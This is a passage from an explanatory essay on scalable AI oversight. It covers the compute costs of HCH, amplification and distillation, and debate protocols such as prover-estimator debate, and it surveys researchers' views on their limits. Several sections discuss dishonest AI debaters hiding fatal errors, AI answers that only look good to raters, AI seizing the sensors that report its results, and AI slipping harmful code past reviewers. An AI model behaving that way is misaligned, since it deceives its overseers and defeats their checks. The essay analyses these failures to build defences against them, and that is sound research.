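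For HCH, the reply to Ord is fairly convincing as long as t stays fixed, because the tree becomes more capable by adding nodes, and each node can keep doing the same kind of short task at a falling price. The reply is less convincing if good decompositions require the best model available, as some of the experiments with recursive models suggest. The nodes that divide questions would then stay expensive, although they make up only a tenth of the nodes in a full tree with ten questions per node.

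The world's total supply of computing also limits the size of the tree. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would grow tenfold about every 18 months, so even someone who kept a constant share of it could add only one level to the tree in that time.

### Making the tree smaller

The formula for N assumes that every node above the bottom asks all b questions and that every question needs a full subtree. In practice many questions would be easy. Suppose each node asks ten questions but only d of them need dividing further, while a single copy can answer each of the others. The number of nodes is then

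N = 1 + b × (1 + d + d² + … + dᴸ⁻²)

For ten levels at 20 cents per node, this gives:

| Questions that need dividing, out of ten (d) | Nodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | $18 |
| 2 | 5,111 | $1,022 |
| 3 | 98,411 | $19,682 |
| 5 | 4,882,811 | $977,000 |
| 10 | 1,111,111,111 | $222 million |

An uneven tree can therefore be very deep and still need little compute, which may be why the four-level trees that Zhang and colleagues tested used so little. But unless d is 1, each extra level multiplies the compute by about d.

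A budget caps the cost of a tree. With $1,000 and nodes at 20 cents each, H at the top has 5,000 calls to give out. If every node divides its share equally among ten questions, the budget covers four full levels but not five, which would take 11,111 nodes. If every node instead gives nearly all of its share to its two hardest questions, the budget covers almost all of the ten-level tree in the second row of the table.

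To do this, H has to know which questions will be hard before he sees the replies. Ought suggests using part of the budget to find out. H can first ask which approach to take to a problem, then ask for the result of following it. With a larger budget for planning, he might divide the problem in a completely different way. This could make the tree much smaller, but planning uses calls too. If the budget runs out, H has to accept a worse answer.

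### Stopping early

Pruning means skipping a branch once its answer can't affect the result. Suppose H wants to know whether any plan survives every objection. He can stop considering plans as soon as he finds one that does, and he can drop a plan as soon as one objection defeats it.

A ten-level tree that alternates between these two kinds of question, with ten options each time, has 1.11 billion nodes and would cost $222 million to run in full. If the answer to the top question is yes and the copies always try a successful option first, they need to examine only one option at every other level and all ten at the rest. That reduces the tree to 22,222 nodes and the cost to about $4,400.

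Pruning can do little better than that for such a question, and the tree still grows tenfold with every two levels. That result also assumes that the copies guess right every time, and copies that could do so would have little need for the tree. If they guess badly, they may have to examine almost the whole tree.

Pruning also slows the tree down, because a copy has to ask its questions in stages, reading some replies before it can decide which other questions to skip. Asking all ten questions at once is fastest, but it may use compute on subtrees that turn out not to matter.

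### Reusing answers

With caching, the compute needed depends on the number of different questions instead of the number of nodes, which made an enormous difference in Hubinger's proof about single cells of a tape. Ought (2018) thought reusing answers was so important that it planned to delay extensive experiments until it had a web app with cache-based automation.

How much caching saves depends on what it stores. Ought considers trees that are exponentially large because, for example, they examine every combination of phrases in a paragraph. If a program could take over 90% of the actions in such a tree, people would still have to do the other 10%. For the ten-level tree, this leaves 111 million nodes, the same number as if the tree had one fewer level.

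Saving complete replies works much better, because a cached reply replaces the whole subtree below it. If half of each node's questions already have saved replies, the branching factor falls to five and the ten-level tree has 2.4 million nodes. If nine out of ten have saved replies, each node starts one new subtree and the tree needs only ten new nodes. The saved replies have to be computed first, so caching helps later questions more than the first.

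For a cached answer to be reused, the questions also have to match. A sorting step may come up millions of times in the same words, but H would usually include details of the particular system when asking "What could go wrong with this transit system?" Treating similar questions as the same would save more compute but risk giving a wrong reply. Budgets make matching harder still. A reply that used five calls may not be good enough for someone who can use 500, so the cache has to record how much work went into each answer.

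With very short messages, caching can eventually stop the exponential growth. If copies may ask only 10⁸ different questions, as in the strictest version of low-bandwidth oversight, a tree with ten questions per node has that many positions by its ninth level. After that, each extra level adds at most 10⁸ questions to answer, at a cost of $20 million. But this saving depends on the same tight message limits that make it hard for the copies to understand what they are doing. With 10³⁰ possible questions, the growth could continue until the 31st level.

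Uneven branches, pruning and caching all reduce the number of new subtrees that each node starts. The tree stops growing exponentially only when this number falls to one or less on average, and some questions, such as the formulas with alternating quantifiers, don't allow that. If some quick method could always cut a tree with polynomially many levels down to polynomially many nodes, one computer could run the smaller tree in polynomial time and solve every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE would then equal P, which hardly any mathematicians believe.

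Ought accepted from the start that the computations would take exponential amounts of compute, because it never planned to run them directly. It hoped a trained model could approximate their results.

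## Cheaper substitutes for running the tree

A model can replace a tree because training can add one level at a time. Once a model gives roughly the same answers as a three-level tree, a person who consults it does the work of a four-level tree without anyone having to run the lower levels again.

### One level per round

In its simplest form, the cycle of amplification and distillation has four steps:

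1. H answers a set of questions alone, and engineers train a model M₁ to predict his answers.
2. H takes a fresh set of questions and may put b subquestions about each one to the current model, Mₙ.
3. Engineers train Mₙ₊₁ to go straight from each question to the answer H gave with Mₙ's help.
4. Mₙ₊₁ replaces Mₙ, and the process returns to step 2.

If every model copied its target perfectly, Mₙ would give the same answers as HCHₙ, the tree with n levels.

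Suppose H asks ten subquestions each time, the goal is a ten-level tree, and each round uses 100,000 questions. M₁ takes 100,000 answers, all from H. In each of the nine later rounds, every question takes ten answers from the model and one from H, so the total is 10 million answers. Running the full tree for each of 100,000 questions would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ answers, or 11 million times as many. Of these 10 million answers, H would still have to give a million himself, which would take about 2,700 years at one day per answer. The total doesn't include the work of training the models.

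This calculation assumes that 100,000 questions are enough in every round. But M₁₀ has to learn to immediately give answers that would take a billion days of work to reach, and these may well be harder to learn than H's unaided answers.

| Training questions needed | Total answers |
|---|---|
| 100,000 in every round | 10 million |
| Twice as many each round | 1.1 billion |
| Ten times as many each round | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

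If the number doubles each round, training still takes about 100,000 times less work than running the trees. If it grows tenfold, training takes eleven times as much work as running them. The questions also have to include the kinds of subquestion H will ask. A model trained only on questions about whole transit systems may do badly when H asks about the price of track.

Models also copy imperfectly. If each new model gets a fraction δ of its target's answers wrong, these mistakes build up from round to round, as human errors do from level to level in a tree. The expected number of mistakes that reach M₁₀'s answer is 10δ if one in ten wrong replies makes H's own answer wrong, but 1,023δ if two in ten do. In the second case, a model that miscopies one answer in a thousand would be nearly useless by the tenth round. Voting helps less than it would among people, because every call in a round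 goes to the same model, which may make the same mistake each time. So even a proof that HCH₁₀ gives good answers wouldn't show that M₁₀ does.

### Predicting H and predicting HCH

Christiano defined versions of HCH that somebody could build, each named after the system that takes the place of the perfect copies:

- HCHᴾ is predictor P's prediction of what H would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ is the answer that a reinforcement learner A gives when it tries to get the best possible rating from H, who can consult max-HCHᴬ while he rates it.

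He also described a market version, in which traders bet on what H will say after consulting the market.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH, which is P's guess at what the ideal, endless tree would say. Suppose P has been trained on thousands of building projects and can forecast the cost of a transit system in a way that nobody can explain. Asked to predict HCH, P might give its own best forecast, on the assumption that such an enormous tree would get the cost right. To produce HCHᴾ, P instead has to predict what H would write after reading several replies, each of which is also a prediction of what H would write. If H could never work out the forecast from those replies, HCHᴾ won't contain it.

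Christiano expected HCHᴾ to be the worse predictor of HCH but the easier one to build. Engineers can record the answers H gives while consulting P and train P on them, but they can't record answers from HCH itself.

None of these substitutes can be more capable than the system it is built on. Every answer from HCHᴾ is an output of P, so P can do anything HCHᴾ can do. H may give a better answer after consulting HCHᴾ, but HCHᴾ improves only if P can learn to predict that better answer.

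The substitutes may also be less capable than the learner or predictor they are built on. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner, but that HCHᴾ probably couldn't match its predictor. This seems plausible because A can give answers that H wouldn't write, such as the unexplained cost forecast, provided that H, with help, rates them highly. But A will also find answers that only look good to H, like the fake plans in a search of a billion. HCHᴾ avoids some of this danger by staying closer to what H would say, which is also why it may be weaker.

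### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle. A short program took the place of H and divided each question in a fixed way. The model had to answer questions about a large collection of facts, such as a network with 64 points, while the program could look up only individual facts.

| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Calls to the program |
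|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, then about the other half | 7,000 |
| Chains of definitions | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then ask about the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Labelled groups | What is the label of the group containing x? | Ask for a point closer to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
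| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching this pattern add up to? | Fill in the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

To find where an item goes after five shuffles, the program queries the model for where it goes after two, then for where an item in that new position goes after two more. The program itself looks up the effect of the last shuffle. For 32 to 63 shuffles, a full tree would need 31 copies of the program on five levels. In training, the program queries the model only twice, because the model has already learned to handle half as many shuffles.

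Real people would be too expensive to consult for every training example, so the team also trained a second model, H′, to predict the program's decisions about which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies. H′ then replaced the program in producing nearly all the examples for the main model. The team trained both models at the same time so that H′ could adapt as the replies it received changed.

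For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. The model in the loop learned all five tasks without seeing those answers, using at most modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the program, because dividing a puzzle is much easier to learn than solving it.

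Both methods started with puzzles of size 8 and worked up to 64. In the loop, the puzzles became larger whenever the model could predict at least 85% of its targets. On the shuffling task, the model was always somewhat less accurate than H′ with the model's help. H′ was slightly less accurate on each set of harder questions than the model was on the easier questions below them, because H′ needed several correct replies at once. Errors passed from level to level, but over five levels they didn't stop the model from learning.

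In the shortest-path task, dividing a question doesn't always produce smaller ones. To find the first step from x to y, the program gives the model that same question, sometimes twice, and compares the answers with each other or with a random neighbour of x. Run as a literal tree, this would never end. It works in training because even a model that answers at random sometimes gives a good step, and the comparison makes good steps more common. A trained substitute can therefore sometimes reach a good answer where the tree would never finish, although nothing guarantees this when H can't compare the answers reliably.

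The experiment is good evidence that the loop can work when somebody already knows how to divide the problem exactly. Christiano and colleagues chose puzzles with known answers so that they could check the results, and they acknowledged that real tasks would need many more examples. They argued that even an inefficient division would do. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from the team, as long as training preserves most of the improvement. If training loses more than the team gained, the next model will be worse than the last.

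### Checking one path

Debate avoids the full tree differently, by following a single path down it. Suppose debater A answers a question and supports the answer with replies to ten subquestions. Debater B picks the reply he thinks is wrong, A defends it with ten more replies, and B picks again. After nine choices they reach the bottom of a ten-level tree, having visited ten of its 1.1 billion nodes, and H judges one small question.

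In amplification, a separate copy of the model answers each subquestion and has no stake in the final result. In debate, debater A answers the subquestions while defending a final answer, so A would gain by lying about one. The judge can trust the replies it doesn't see only because debater B could have chosen any of them for scrutiny, and would have chosen a false one.

Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up the evaluation of a large computation, since in principle someone could follow every branch. He divides the case for safety into two parts. The full computation has to be safe even with small disturbances, and training has to produce something close to it. Debate therefore doesn't remove the need for a good tree. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* likewise assumes that the target is typically a recursive tree, with human judgments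 at the bottom, that costs too much to run in full. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

The original theory of debate allowed both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed an impossible search to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the honest debater to be efficient as well as the judge. Their basic protocol is short:

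1. A writes out every step of the work, including a prediction of what people would say wherever the work depends on human judgment.
2. B points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step, asks a person at most one question, and decides whether A or B is right.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions might tell A to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and deciding whether a study has one takes judgment. Whether A goes through 500 studies or 50,000, B can challenge the decision about one of them, and a person then checks only that study. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

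People often disagree, so another version lets A predict a probability, for instance that three-quarters of people would call the study flawed. If B objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The sample size doesn't grow with T, but it grows with K², where K measures how much a small error in these probabilities can change the final result. K is small when the result is an average of many yes-or-no answers, since a few mistakes hardly affect it, but large when the result depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, since one changed answer reverses it.

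The constant can also be large. With K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to settle a single challenge (taking natural logarithms). A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system could presumably manage with far fewer answers, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a small number will be enough.

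Irving thinks the result should relativise, and it does, because the protocol relies on competition between two debaters instead of rewriting the computation as algebra. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.

After training, an operator would run the debate without any people and trust A's answer unless B objected, so B's skill matters as much as the judge's.

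### Work too long to write out

In this protocol, A has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, explains why this may be impractical. During training, a model can learn a shortcut that takes very few steps, but a person may need an explanation about as long as the training data to see why the shortcut works.

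Under a standard assumption about computers, a program that imitates human reasoning could do the same work with only polynomially more steps. But if the model takes a million steps, and each one takes a million human-sized steps to justify, the full argument has a trillion steps, and A can't write it out.

Recursion seems to solve this. A writes out only the million steps he took, B picks one, and A expands it into a million human-sized steps. B then picks one of those for the judge. A has written two million steps instead of a trillion. The saving is even greater with more layers, because the work grows linearly with the number of layers while the full argument grows exponentially.

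B has to know which step to pick. In the shorter protocol, he can check every step against what a person would say, but here a step may be a claim that neither debater can check.

### An error that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this problem had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

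Their best-known example uses prime numbers, and a small version shows how it works. A claims that 221 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 15. A therefore divides his claim into four smaller ones:

| Claim by A | True? |
|---|---|
| No number from 2 to 4 divides 221 | Yes |
| No number from 5 to 7 divides 221 | Yes |
| No number from 8 to 10 divides 221 | Yes |
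| No number from 11 to 14 divides 221 | No, because 221 = 13 × 17 |

B can show that 221 isn't prime without finding a factor. If it were prime, dividing 2²²⁰ by 221 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 16, so B knows that one of the four claims is false, but not which one.

With 221, B can try all the numbers. If A's number is instead the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each, a quick test still shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors with an ordinary computer. If A divides the possible factors into ten ranges at each step, B has to guess correctly about 300 times in a row. He almost always ends up at a true claim and loses, even though A doesn't know where the error is either.

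The judge can't side with B just because B insists there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest B would say the same about a sound argument. The quick test would settle the matter in this example, but in other cases the judge may not be able to check B's reason for doubting the argument.

Amplification has the same weakness, even though its participants aren't competing. Suppose H asks each of many copies of a model whether the large number has a factor in a different range. Each copy searches its range and reports that there is almost certainly no factor there. Every reply is reasonable, but H will reach the wrong conclusion if he treats the replies as independent and combines them. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an important limitation of both methods.

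It is unclear how common such arguments are. One reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that such an argument must spread the chance of error thinly over many places, which may usually be difficult. The reply was that weaker versions are common whenever someone asks for the best of something, because more searching might always find a better one. B can often win those debates if he gets more time. When the debate is about a large number's secret factors, extra time makes almost no difference until B finds a factor.

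The same post suggests letting B test whether A has the ability he claims. B could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of A about the result. If A says there are no factors, B can produce them. But A might answer honestly that he doesn't know, and the test then proves something only if the two numbers are equally hard to factor. The reply to this objection conceded that nobody knew how to define equal difficulty usefully. For some problems, B also can't make a convincing test with a known answer.

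### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task. The prover, Alice, still divides the claim into parts, but the estimator, Bob, no longer has to pick the false one. He estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice chooses which part to examine next. She earns a reward only if she can tell whether Bob's estimate was too high or too low, and the size of the reward depends on how far off he was. At the bottom, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

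In the 221 example, Bob knows that the number isn't prime and gives each of the four claims a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't do much better. If she picks a range that has no factor in it, Bob's estimate is off by a quarter. With ten ranges in each of ten rounds, he would be off by only one part in ten billion at the end, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding an error that she can't find herself.

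To show that an honest Alice can win, the proof makes two main assumptions:

- Alice can correctly answer every subquestion that could come up, not just the original question.
- The argument is stable. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. That majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten parts that must all be true has a ρ of 10, because each part could fail on a different occasion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that scientific evidence may often be stable while mathematical proofs are not, and that debaters could have a computer check the proofs instead.

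If an argument isn't stable, the protocol may reject it even when it is correct and both debaters know this. But a dishonest Alice still can't win on average. The paper treats this as the safer kind of failure, which it is as long as people don't respond to losing correct answers by switching to a less cautious method.

Stability also affects how many debates training takes. If Bob had to guess which of ten parts contained the error in each of ten rounds, he would find it about once in ten billion debates. When ρ is 4, the new protocol gives a useful signal after roughly 4¹⁰ debates, or about a million. When ρ is 10, it takes about as many debates as guessing.

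Bob himself may need a lot of computation. The proof's upper bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. With ten parts, that factor alone is about a billion, nearly the size of the ten-level tree. The theory is therefore meant for arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time. Bob may need less computation than the bound allows, and UK AISI's list of open problems includes lowering the bound or proving that it can't be lowered.

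According to a July 2026 revision of the paper, an earlier version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance that one part is wrong given what happens to others). The correct definition uses each part's overall chance of being wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

Even with the correction, the theorem shows only that a good Bob exists for any given Alice. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find a similar Bob some other way. The theorem's guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, so a particular debate can still go wrong. Irving adds that Alice and Bob need roughly the same knowledge and abilities. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide things that Bob can't estimate.

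### Oversight after HCH

In 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project that aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people within four years. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Introducing Superalignment* that the project would continue to work on methods like debate and amplification. He expected these methods, along with others such as studying models' internal workings, to contribute much to aligning AI systems that could help with alignment research at about a human level.

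Leike's method was recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of a more capable AI. This is close to max-HCHᴬ, since the AI learns to produce work that H, with help, rates highly. Leike's argument for safety depended on whether a team of weaker agents could defend itself against a stronger one. In the same discussion, Christiano said that this argument "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH".

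When asked what Christiano had meant, Leike said he wasn't entirely sure, but he was interested in whether a motivated person, helped by a smart AI, can catch harmful code that an equally smart AI tries to slip past them. If the person usually catches it, the method may work whether or not an enormous tree of people would be wise. This claim is narrower than the one behind HCH and much easier to test, because researchers can plant harmful code and see whether reviewers find it.

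Christiano was more worried about judging work by its results. An AI rewarded for good results might do best by taking control of the sensors or computers that report them. He preferred to have people judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, but acknowledged that they may reject the best plans if the AI knows about consequences they can't foresee. Their system would then fall behind less cautious ones. In 2023 he didn't think either problem was serious yet.

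Leike and Christiano also agreed about how far these methods would go. Leike had never seen a good reason to think they would work for AI of unlimited ability, but he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle for alignment research for some time. Christiano thought obfuscated arguments were a large part of what stopped the methods from scaling indefinitely, though he saw little sign that they mattered in practice for systems only modestly better than people. Irving later said he thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem, so the lack of evidence may not be reassuring.

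Christiano said that dividing up tasks had become a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the AI labs. Some researchers also kept more of HCH's original aim. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes a programme of debates between AIs with a human moderator. As in HCH, the aim is for every answer that people rely on to lead back to a situation in which a person fully understood why it was correct. Bowman's method uses people who can look at evidence together with the models, rather than imaginary copies who answer alone.

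According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a convincing safety argument would need debate plus a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour. Even then, the argument covers only low-stakes uses, where a single mistake does little harm, and it requires training to continue while people use the system.

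Good human input may be the hardest of these to replace with better mathematics. Irving says that if people are biased in the same direction, the full tree could be unsafe even before anyone approximates it. Some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of human error, but they can't make every biased judgment harmless. This particularly concerns him because many organisations plan to use these methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.
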